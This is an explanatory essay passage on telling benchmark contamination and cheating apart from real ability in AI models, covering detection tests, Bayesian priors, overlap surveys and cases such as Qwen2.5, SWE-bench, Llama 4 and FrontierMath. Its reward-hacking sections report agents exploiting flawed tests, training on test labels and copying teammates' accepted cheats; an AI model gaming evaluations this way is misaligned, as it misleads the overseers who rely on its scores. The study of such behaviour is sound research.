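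Post-Hoc Dataset Inference trains a small model to imitate the original text, so it doesn't need unseen text. When that model had only 2,000 documents to learn from, its imitations were so poor that a program could usually tell them from the originals without using the suspect model. Using imitations from a generator trained on far more text raised the number of correct answers from 12 to 23 out of 32, but few benchmarks contain that much text.

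CoDeC puts another question from the same dataset into the prompt and checks whether the model's confidence falls. An extra example usually helps with unfamiliar material, so the method treats frequent falls as a sign of contamination. Zarzecki and colleagues tested it on GSM8K's training questions with three OLMo 2 models that had all trained on them. The score was 0.86 for the smallest model, 0.56 for the middle one and 0.17 for the largest. They used default settings throughout, and more careful tuning might have helped.

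The three methods had a 60% success rate. A method that always answered no would have been right about 66% of the time, because the model had not trained on the data in 220 of the 335 cases.

LLM Dataset Inference, the most accurate of the three methods, flagged 23 of the 48 parts that the models had trained on (48%) and 14 of the 96 that they had not (15%), a likelihood ratio of 3.3. But it flagged none of the test parts, so all 14 false alarms were on the training parts of datasets. Among training parts alone, it flagged 23 of the 48 seen and 14 of the 24 unseen, so a positive result there was no evidence of contamination. Eight of the false alarms came from one Polish dataset, so these rates could be quite different in another collection.

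Mismatched comparisons are easy to create by accident. In six of their trials, Shihab and colleagues took the seen and unseen texts from different collections, and a program using only the text could tell them apart with an AUC of about 0.95. Any contamination test could have appeared to succeed on those texts without detecting memorization, so they based their main conclusions on other trials.

### How much exposure a test can miss

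A clean result means little unless we know how much contamination the test could have found. Shihab and colleagues showed that this depends on three quantities:

- *α*, the share of the benchmark's questions that the model has seen
- *e*, the difference between the average test scores of seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations
- *m*, the number of questions tested

If a share *α* of the questions score higher by *e*, the average over the whole benchmark rises by *α* × *e*. Random variation in that average has a standard deviation of 1/√*m*, so the rise amounts to *α* × *e* × √*m* standard deviations. To keep false positives at 5% and still detect contamination 80% of the time, this must be at least 2.486, the sum of 1.645 for the first requirement and about 0.841 for the second. The smallest share that the test can reliably detect is therefore

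*α* = 2.486 / (*e* × √*m*)

With *e* = 0.5 and 500 questions, the smallest detectable share is 2.486 / (0.5 × 22.4), or about 22%. If the model has seen fewer than 111 of the 500 questions, the test will miss the contamination more often than the usual standard allows. It misses about half the time when the model has seen 15% of the questions, and about two-thirds of the time when it has seen 11%. Halving the smallest detectable share would take four times as many questions, which most benchmarks don't have.

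The 22% figure also depends on the tester knowing exactly how a clean model would score. With 250 clean questions for comparison, the smallest detectable share rises to 39%, and with 60, the number in Anand's audit, it rises to 68%.

*e* depends on the test and the form of the leak. Shihab and colleagues gave a small model four copies of some reading-comprehension questions in different forms and measured how far its likelihood scores shifted. The last column shows the formula's result for 500 questions, again assuming the clean average is known.

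| What the model saw | *e* | Smallest detectable share |
|---|---|---|
| Exact questions and answers | 1.01 | 11% |
| Paraphrases | 0.70 | 16% |
| The same words in shuffled order | 0.44 | 25% |
| Answers only | about 0 | None |

The model had seen these questions recently, and a leak early in a long training run would probably leave a weaker signal. The simple likelihood tests in the code competition were also weaker. If their scores follow a normal distribution, an AUC of 0.6 corresponds to an *e* of about 0.36, so a test on 500 files would need about 31% of them to be in the training data.

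The formula was too optimistic when Shihab and colleagues used it to plan tests. They tried it on 12 combinations of small models and text collections, nine of which passed their checks for a fair comparison. In each, they used the formula to calculate how many items they would need for an 80% chance of detecting 20% exposure. The actual detection rates were lower in all nine, ranging from 1% to 74%. Tests typically needed about 1.7 times the calculated number of items.

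The measured values of *e* held up fairly well, so they were probably not the main problem. The researchers suspect that the normal approximation behind the formula breaks down in small samples, and the formula gave sample sizes of only 14 to 72 items. They also used a cautious significance test, which lowers power, and their experiments don't separate the two causes. A planning method that simulated the actual test did better, with detection rates of about 79% to 92% in eight of the nine cases. In the ninth, it gave no sample size. The formula gave 22 items for that case, and the test then detected the contamination 1% of the time.

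The approximation should be better with 500 questions, but it is still safer to treat 22% as a best case. For a closed model, an outsider usually can't measure *e*, because that requires questions the model is known to have seen.

Rewording tests compare a model's accuracy on original and reworded questions. Like twin tests, they miss any gain from leaked questions that carries over to the comparison questions. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) measured this carryover by fine-tuning four models on a hundred leaked questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on rewordings the models had never seen, so a rewording test would miss an estimated 76% of the gain, with an uncertainty range of 50% to 113%.

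In one study, the rule for declaring contamination detected a ten-point advantage from wording alone in only 5 to 11% of audits. The study found no advantage pointing to exposure in five public models on two benchmarks, but in the least certain case the margin of error allowed for an advantage of up to 21 points. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* found that later training can also remove the traces that contamination tests rely on.

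### What the results do to the odds

Because Cooper and colleagues knew which passages were in the training data, their completion rates give a true likelihood ratio for a single passage. A model that has seen the passage is 7.54 / 1.84, or 4.1, times as likely to produce the correct ten-token ending as one that hasn't, and 92.46 / 98.16, or 0.94, times as likely to fail. The table shows how these ratios, and those for LLM Dataset Inference, change a prior probability of 20% that the model has seen the material.

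| Result | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Model completes the passage | 4.1 | 51% |
| Model fails to complete it | 0.94 | 19% |
| LLM Dataset Inference positive | 3.3 | 45% |
| LLM Dataset Inference negative | 0.61 | 13% |

A positive result from either test should raise suspicion considerably, but it doesn't settle whether the benchmark leaked. If a test keeps false positives at 5% and nearly always catches the kind of leak in question, a positive result multiplies the odds of a leak by about 20. The tiny *p*-values that Oren and colleagues obtained for repeated leaks are stronger evidence, but they don't raise the odds as much as they seem to, because they account only for luck. When a *p*-value is that small, a pattern in the published order is a more likely innocent explanation than luck.

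Multiplying the ratio from a contamination test by the ratio from a surprising score is valid only if the two results would be unrelated in a clean model, and for completion tests they probably aren't. In each of the three model families for which Anand tested two sizes, the larger model completed more of the clean controls at an 80% cut. A more capable model is likely to be better both at solving problems and at guessing how they end, so real ability could produce both a high score and a positive test. It helps to run the test on controls that the same model has never seen, because they show how well it can guess.

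Negative results usually change the odds much less. If a rewording test detects a ten-point advantage 11% of the time at best, a negative result multiplies the odds of such an advantage by at least 0.89, which lowers a 20% probability to no lower than about 18%. A negative result from a more powerful test can lower the odds further, but only for the leaks that test can detect. For example, a negative result from the order test makes it very unlikely that a model like Oren and colleagues' was trained on ten exact copies of the benchmark file in its published order, but hardly changes the probability that it was trained on one copy or on shuffled questions.

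## How common contamination and cheating are

The 20% prior in the examples of contamination tests was only an illustration. For cheating in chess, Maharaj and colleagues could start from Viswanathan Anand's guess of 1 in 10,000, and Chess.com has published estimates of 1 to 2%. For benchmarks, the prior depends on the accusation. Almost every model trained on web text has probably seen some test questions, so the prior for that accusation, the mildest, is close to 100%. AI agents exploit flaws in tests at rates from 0% to more than 90%, depending on the model and the task. No one seems to have measured how often developers deliberately inflate scores.

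### Test questions in public web text

In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search engine for 46 terabytes of the kind of text that developers train on, and used it to look for questions from 24 benchmarks. For each question, the program takes the 50-character string that starts at each word and checks whether that exact string appears anywhere in the text. The researchers call a question dirty if at least 80% of its strings appear, suspicious if 20 to 80% do, and clean otherwise. For reading tests, they searched for the passage instead of the question.

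The table gives the percentage of dirty questions for eight of the benchmarks. The Pile and DCLM-baseline are model training datasets with text up to 2020 and 2022, respectively. The last two columns cover successive web crawls from early 2025.

| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl | Next crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exams) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
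| SQuAD (reading) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| MATH-500 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 7.8 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In DCLM-baseline, seven of the 24 benchmarks had more than 10% dirty questions and 14 had less than 1%. Some of the zeros only reflect when the benchmark was released. The 2024 AIME could not appear in text from 2022, and Humanity's Last Exam came out in the same month as the first of the two crawls, so its zeros are weak evidence about models trained since then.

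The rates also change a lot from one crawl to the next. SQuAD's rate rose from 2.7% to 33%, while GSM8K's fell from 5.5% to 0.8%. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so a match may only mean that the crawl included the article. The true overlap could also be higher, since the search misses reworded copies.

Xu and colleagues looked at where the matches came from and found ordinary explanations. Some benchmarks take their questions from websites, other quizzes reuse benchmark questions, and papers and blogs quote them as examples.

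Developers also train on specialised data, which may contain far more of a benchmark than general web text does. Abhishek Anand, whose audit of completion tests used MATH-500, also searched the full training data of the open model OLMo 2 for 15 consecutive words from the middle of each problem. He found a match for 183 (53%) of the 346 problems that were long enough. A 25-word passage, which is very unlikely to match by chance, appeared for 77 of 219 problems (35%). Only 8% of the 15-word passages appeared in the general web text of DCLM-baseline, so most of the copies were in data focused on mathematics. Xu and colleagues, using a stricter matching rule, had found 3.2% of MATH-500 in DCLM-baseline. Estimates of a benchmark's contamination therefore depend on both the matching rule and the collection searched.

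### From overlap to an inflated score

Finding a question in the training data does not show that its presence raised the score. Singh argues that an audit needs to establish what the model saw and, separately, estimate what difference it made. The planting experiments showed that this difference can be small when a few copies are diluted in a lot of other text. In OLMo 2's data, the median MATH-500 passage that Anand found appeared only three times.

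It also matters whether a question leaked with its answer, since leaks without answers had little effect in the translation experiments. Xu and colleagues used a language model to sort the dirty questions by whether the correct answer appeared alongside. The answer appeared with about 85% of the dirty questions in DCLM-baseline but only 64% in the January 2025 crawl, where another 30% appeared without an answer. Between 1% and 3% in each collection were accidental matches, usually with very short questions.

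The overlap also limits how much a score can rise. Suppose that a model would honestly answer 60% of MMLU correctly, and that it memorises the answer to every dirty question in DCLM-baseline. If those questions are as hard as the rest, it gains only on the 40% of them that it would have missed:

0.277 × 0.40 ≈ 0.11

That is 11 points, so even perfect memorisation of this material could not explain the whole 15-point surprise in the worked example. A model that would score 90% without memorisation could gain less than 3 points. If 53% of the questions were in the training data, as Anand found for MATH-500, the first model could gain up to 21 points.

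The prior probability that a model is contaminated depends on how a critic defines contamination. If one leaked question is enough, nearly every model trained on the web is contaminated with MMLU. The prior must be much lower if the critic claims that leaked questions added 15 points to the score, and we cannot estimate it by counting test questions that appear in the training data.

### What developers disclose

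Outsiders can search the training data of only a few models, because most leading developers keep theirs secret. For the other models, a search of the public web shows what the training data might include, but the developer may have filtered out the benchmark or added private data that contain it. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that testing a company's model can itself lead to contamination. Evaluators send the test questions to the company's servers, and the company may store them and train later models on them.

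Zhang and colleagues checked what 30 developers had published about the overlap between their flagship model's training data and the tests they reported. Nine of the 30 had published enough to be useful, four by releasing the data and five by describing their method and results. The researchers did not judge whether the methods were any good, so the standard was fairly low.

A year later, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of 13 companies adequately disclosed this overlap. They included OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer, which had all passed in the earlier survey. The two surveys used different criteria and looked at different models, so we can't conclude that these companies had become more secretive about overlap in particular.

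The latest survey, by Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) in *Benchmark Contamination*, covers 38 documents, including developers' reports on their models, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations. Only 21% mentioned the issue of test questions in the training data, and only 5% fully reported how they had dealt with it. The coders checked only the first score in each document's main text, so they may have missed disclosures about other scores. Developers' reports disclosed the least. Angulo and colleagues suggest this is because each report covers dozens of evaluations in limited space.

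Silence is weak evidence of contamination because it is so common. If developers with clean models say nothing 79% of the time, silence multiplies the odds of contamination by at most 1 / 0.79, or about 1.3, even if developers with contaminated models always say nothing. Angulo and colleagues want developers to be able to report "unknown" and give a reason, which would at least distinguish those who checked from those who didn't.

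Independent scores would help, but they are rare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time. Differences in test set-up could explain much of the disagreement.

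### Deliberate inflation by developers

A count of contaminated models would not tell us how many developers cheat. Opoku and Banahene warn that a positive result from their audit does not show that a named developer trained on the benchmark. Sometimes the fault is in the benchmark itself. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examines public collections of brain scans in which duplicate images and scans of the same patient undermine the tests. Anyone who uses the official split into training and test data inherits the problem, and the paper explicitly does not accuse anyone of fraud.

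Nobody seems to have surveyed machine-learning researchers about how often they have inflated benchmark scores. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggested that a survey of questionable practices "could easily be conducted in machine learning". Admissions and retractions cannot show how common this is, because we don't know how many cases stayed hidden.

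Surveys of scientists in general give some idea of how many will admit to misconduct. Fanelli (2009), in *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?*, pooled earlier surveys and found that about 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data or results at least once. Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, surveyed 6,813 academics in the Netherlands and estimated that 4.3% had fabricated data or results in the previous three years and 4.2% had falsified them. They used randomised response, a method in which chance partly determines each answer, so that no single "yes" incriminates anyone but researchers can still estimate the overall rate. This method may explain part of the difference from Fanelli's figure. Only about a fifth of the academics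 invited at the participating institutions responded, and they may not be typical.

Milder practices are much more common. In the Dutch survey, 17.5% said they frequently failed to submit valid negative results for publication. Selective reporting of benchmark scores is a similar practice, so its prior should probably be much higher than the prior for secretly training on the test.

Even a perfect survey of individuals would not give the rate for models, because large teams build them. Suppose that 4% of people would inflate a score, independently of one another. If any one of 50 team members could do it alone and unnoticed, the chance that at least one of them would is

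1 − 0.96^50 ≈ 0.87

But if it required three particular people to agree, the chance would be 0.04^3, or about 1 in 16,000. The same survey result is therefore compatible with a prior of 87% and with one even lower than Anand's guess about chess. Neither prior is realistic, since colleagues influence each other and a manager can put pressure on a whole team. A critic who borrows a misconduct rate from academic science has to assume something about how many people must take part and how much they influence each other, and that assumption can matter more than the rate itself.

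### Exploits by the models

Evaluation exploits, usually called reward hacking, are easier to measure because researchers can give agents a flawed test and watch what they do. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), 17 models attempted 38 tasks once each. The instructions asked them to reach a pass mark and did not suggest exploiting the test, but every model exploited at least three tasks. The exploit rate was 30.5% on tasks that resembled a research pipeline and 2.9% on the rest. On one task, some agents contaminated the text classifiers they were building by training them on the test labels.

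Rates are higher when researchers deliberately leave shortcuts in the tasks. *BAITBENCH* (2026) left them in machine-learning tasks, and 57.1% of its judgments found that the agent's final solution had exploited a shortcut. The figure ranged from 16.3% to 82.5% across task types. Adding a prompt about the validity of the results lowered the rate by only 6 percentage points on average.

These figures can't serve as priors for an ordinary benchmark, because it may have few flaws to exploit. But an exploit rate limits how much exploits can add to a score. If a model exploits 2.9% of the tasks in a benchmark, exploits can add at most 2.9 percentage points to its score. To gain 15 points this way, it would have to exploit at least 15% of the tasks.

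An average rate can also hide large differences between runs. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) let models play series of games while remembering earlier ones. Models often needed several games to discover an exploit, but after using one they were much more likely to do so again. If a model discovers an exploit in one run in ten and uses it on every later task in that run, the average cheating rate will be at most 10%, but a few scores will be badly inflated and the rest unaffected.

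### How the setting changes the rate

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how much an agent's surroundings affect its behaviour. Agents wrote code for problems in which one of the tests was faulty and failed correct code. The instructions forbade the kind of cheating that would pass the faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. In some experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' work.

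| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from teammates, working alone | 7% |
| The same, plus a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, almost always marked as rejected after an AI reviewer read it | 34% |

The contrast between 7% and 94% overstates the effect of the teammate's example, because the team instructions also included the statement about acceptance. Another experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate of OpenAI's gpt-4.1 from 9% to 86%. The rate also rose for two newer OpenAI models, from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra and from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna. The example alone therefore had a large effect, though its size depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5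 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen an accepted cheat.

The rate of cheating also depended on the problem. In networks of 256 agents where nobody warned the others, the share that cheated on the first problem reached 30%. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, with or without warnings.

If a surprising score multiplies the odds of an exploit by 5, a prior probability of 7% rises to 27%, and one of 94% rises to 99%. A critic who knows which model produced the score but not what the agent could see while it worked can't tell which prior to use. Both priors also come from problems that an honest agent could not pass, which gives agents an unusually strong reason to cheat. The rate could be much lower than 7% in a typical benchmark run, with one agent and tests that mostly work.

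### Choosing a comparison group

The reference-class problem, which already arose with Nakamura, is the difficulty of deciding which group's rate to use as the prior. A critic of a new model might use the rate of contamination or cheating among all models, earlier models from the same laboratory, or other models with surprising scores.

An average over all models can be a poor guide to any one of them. On the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, it would combine models that never exploited a task with one that did so 13.9% of the time. For contamination, grouping by benchmark may be more useful, since 28% of MMLU was dirty in DCLM-baseline and most of the other benchmarks had hardly any matches.

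A laboratory's earlier models seem like a closer comparison because the same people may have used the same data and methods, though methods change between releases. Vaid's results and the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* would suggest a rate near zero for recent Claude models. But Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied exploits from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A single laboratory also has few models to compare. If investigators checked five of them thoroughly and found nothing wrong, the true rate could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level, even treating the five as independent.

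Models with surprising scores are the most tempting comparison group and the easiest to misuse. Imagine 1,000 models, 20 of which have inflated scores. Suppose half of the inflated scores look surprising and, as in the worked example, 1 in 28 of the honest scores do too. Then 10 inflated scores and 35 honest ones look surprising, so a surprising score has a 10 in 45 (22%) chance of being inflated.

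Bayes' rule gives the same 22% if we start from the 2% rate among all models and multiply the odds by 14, the likelihood ratio for a surprise. But a critic who starts from 22% and then multiplies the odds by 14 gets 80%, because this counts the surprise twice. For real models, nobody knows the figure that corresponds to the 22%. Finding it would require investigating every model with a surprising score, including those nobody has accused.

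## Accusations that began with a high score

Researchers, journalists and model developers have looked closely at only a few surprising scores. These cases show what kind of evidence can settle an accusation, but not how often accusations are right, because people remember confirmed scandals and forget suspicions that came to nothing. In the imaginary group of 1,000 models, 10 inflated scores and 35 honest ones looked surprising, so 22% of the surprising scores were inflated. If half of those inflated scores became famous but only one in ten of the honest ones did, the famous cases would be 5 inflated scores and 3 or 4 honest ones. Anyone who counted only the famous cases would conclude that almost 60% of surprising scores are inflated.

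Epoch AI checked developers' reported scores on GPQA without first suspecting any of them. It took the best model it had tested from each developer it follows and compared the developer's score with the result of its own runs. Most were close, which suggests that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically. However, the comparison could not detect contamination, because a model that has memorised the questions would do just as well in Epoch AI's runs.

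### Qwen2.5 and the coin-toss rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, but gave rewards at random instead of for correct answers, which should have taught the model nothing. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, the model's MATH-500 score still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. Llama and OLMo 2 models trained with random rewards improved little or got worse.

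Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen had seen the problems before. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, they gave several models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often each model completed the rest exactly. The table gives the percentages.

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
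| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The problems in the last two rows came out after the Qwen2.5 models. If the endings of MATH-500 problems were easy to guess, Llama should have guessed more of them. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B were just better at guessing, it should have completed some of the 130 new problems. The low figure for MinervaMath, an older benchmark, is harder to interpret because its endings are typically twice as long as those of MATH-500.

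Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only the first 60% of the words. Llama scored 2.4% on the same test, and Qwen scored 2.0% on truncated problems from LiveMathBench. Mathematical ability probably explains little of Qwen's MATH-500 score, because the truncated text stops before the question is asked.

Abhishek Anand's audit of completion tests produced no false exact matches at a 60% cut, and he describes the 54.6% as consistent with his results. The case for contamination is about as strong as it can be without access to the training data.

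Wu and colleagues don't accuse Alibaba of deliberately training on the test, and they quote no reply from the company. They point out that GitHub repositories contain benchmark problems with their official solutions, and a model trained on these by accident would complete the problems just as well as one trained on them deliberately.

It is also less certain that the leak caused the gain from random rewards, though Wu and colleagues offer a mechanism. The training method restrains updates that move a token's probability more than 20% above or below its old value. If the old probability was 50%, the limits are 40% and 60%, and random pushes in the two directions roughly cancel out. If it was 85%, the upper limit is 102%, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit has any effect and the probability tends to drift upwards. Random rewards would therefore make tokens that were already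 very likely even more likely. For a leaked problem, those would be the tokens of the memorised answer.

But a well-practised skill would also produce very likely tokens, so the mechanism could also strengthen real ability. To separate these possibilities, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Correct rewards improved its results steadily, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. They concluded that strong mathematical ability could not be the explanation, because it should have helped on the new problems too.

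The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. Long calculations with decimal answers differ from competition problems in ways besides being new, and the experimenters also changed the correct reward to give partial credit for close answers. The 2025 AIME is a better comparison because its problems resemble the leaked ones. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the gains from random rewards largely vanished there, which supports Wu and colleagues, although the contest has only 30 problems.

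Part of the surprise came from a starting score that was too low. The usual procedure puts each question into Qwen's official chat format, which was absent from the base model's training. Wu and colleagues found that the model did much better on plain text, and that most of its apparent improvement only brought it back to its plain-text score. A critic who used the chat-format score as the baseline would have underestimated the model's ability before the random rewards began.

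Other researchers explain the gain without assuming that answers leaked. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained models with random rewards on "questions" made of randomly chosen tokens, which no model could have memorised. The outcome depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem preceded the tokens, and the pattern appeared in OLMo 2 and Llama as well as Qwen. The paper argues that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) defends its experiments by noting that none of its training datasets is among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This defence is partial because a list of sources can't rule out copies in web text, and the strongest evidence of a leak concerns the test problems rather than these datasets.

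*Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and training settings. The 21.4 points prompted the investigation, but they are consistent with every proposed explanation. The unfinished problems settled the narrower question of whether Qwen had seen the test.

### Passing nearly impossible tests

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks based on real problems in open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of the problem and the old code, then writes a fix. The fix passes if it satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, and developers soon quoted scores on it in most major releases.

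OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI became suspicious because its own model, GPT-5.2, had solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. The best score had also risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, but that was not alarming in itself.

The difficulty came from the tests. In one task, taken from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter named "edit_only" that the description doesn't explicitly ask for, so a good programmer could fix the problem and still fail the tests. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter with this name around version 4.1, and decided to include it because hidden tests would check for new behaviour.

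Suppose that a model with no knowledge of the later code would guess the right name once in 50 attempts, and a model that had read about it would give the right name half the time. A single success then has a likelihood ratio of 25, about five times the highest ratio that a score of exactly 75% could give in the worked example. These numbers are invented, but a correct name is a different kind of evidence from a high score, because an unexpectedly able model can answer hard questions but has no good way to work out an arbitrary name.

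The Django example also shows that such a leak can happen without any intent to cheat. GPT-5.2 seems to have been trained on the project's release notes, which any AI developer might include in training data because programmers need them. The notes happened to contain part of the answer to a test question.

To see whether other developers' models had the same problem, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem description. Gemini recited both when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5 was given the answers and could have leaked them, so OpenAI had a second model check the strongest examples for leaks, then reviewed the published ones by hand. The post includes no replies from Anthropic or Google.

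OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model recognised, so the size of the inflation is unknown. The 31 nearly impossible tasks account for 6.2 points of GPT-5.2's score, but some of those successes may have been good guesses, and exposure may also have helped with easier tasks. All three models showed signs of exposure, so the evidence doesn't point to any one developer.

Engineers audited 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Most of the flawed tests either required one particular way of writing the fix or checked for features that the description never mentioned. If no model could pass those 82 tasks without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. OpenAI calls the tasks extremely difficult or impossible, so the limit isn't strict, but a score of 95% would be suspicious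 however capable the model was. This is an unusual case in which a score alone could be strong evidence of exposure, and it depends on the earlier audit.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which its probes had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro then attracted attention too, because it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a second audit, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

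Most of the flaws would make a good solution fail, so they don't explain the 57-point rise, but they do make the final score look odd. Human reviewers judged 249 of the 731 tasks to be broken. For about 69 of these, the main flaw was a test that accepted incomplete work. The other 180 had tests that were too strict or instructions that were incomplete or misleading. The best result, 80.3%, included only 144 failures, so even if all of them were among those 180 tasks, the model must have passed at least 36 of the 180. It may have inferred the missing requirements from the surrounding code, or it may have seen the original fixes. Looking at how it passed those tasks could help show which happened, but another calculation about the rise would not.

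### Llama 4 and the version nobody could download

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. A version labelled "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" had a rating of 1417 on the voting site Chatbot Arena, according to Particle News' *Meta faces backlash over use of experimental AI model for benchmark testing*. People who tried the released models were often disappointed.

An anonymous poster claimed to be resigning because company leaders had suggested mixing benchmark test sets into the later stages of training to make the results look acceptable. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* reproduced the post. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, replied that the claim was "simply not true" and that Meta would never do this. He attributed the models' uneven quality to outside services that needed a few days to get their versions working properly,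 according to ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*.

Neither statement is strong evidence. Anyone can write an anonymous post. A company would deny the charge whether or not it was true, so the likelihood ratio of a denial is close to 1, unless lying would seriously harm the person making it.

The operators of Chatbot Arena had better information. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), they said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to please human voters. They released more than 2,000 of that version's contests to the public, promised to test the unmodified, downloadable version and changed their policies. Wiggers, in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models*, reported that the unmodified version ranked below three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

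The heise online article *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the site did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had correctly labelled this one as experimental. But Meta had not mentioned that the results did not apply to the model people could download.

This discovery did not confirm the anonymous accusation. Chatbot Arena has no fixed questions, so Meta had no test set to train on, and the rating of 1417 was not evidence that it had done so. The customised model had won the votes that produced that rating. No statistical analysis of the rating could have exposed the problem, because the misleading part was the suggestion that the public was getting the same model. Testing the released version revealed the problem almost immediately.

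Later statements went beyond the leaderboard. When Yann LeCun left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, The Decoder's report on the interview, notes that LeCun had recently said he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama. He may therefore have been repeating what colleagues told him, and he was leaving after a public disagreement about the company's direction. But Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, writes that Meta later admitted to using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores.

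The evidence therefore supports a charge of selective reporting, which was also misconduct if LeCun is right that the team was fudging its results. The original charge of training on test sets remains unproven. A company that misreports results in one way is probably more likely to misreport them in another, so the admission should raise suspicion somewhat, but nobody has measured by how much.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

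FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI created to test AI models. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2% of them, when the previous best was 2.0%. The odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of about 16, compared with 2 in the worked example. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Romer recalls that many people found the claim "literally unbelievable".

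It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the solutions, except for a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch would keep to itself. Epoch was still finalising that set, so it could not yet have used it to check o3.

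Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised for the secrecy and said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Several commenters objected that OpenAI could keep this agreement and still run the test on many trial versions, using the scores to decide what to develop further. Nat McAleese of OpenAI denied this too, saying that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. The LessWrong poster found this plausible for the December version, because OpenAI had received the problems so shortly before the announcement. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he personally thought the score was legitimate, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run an independent test.

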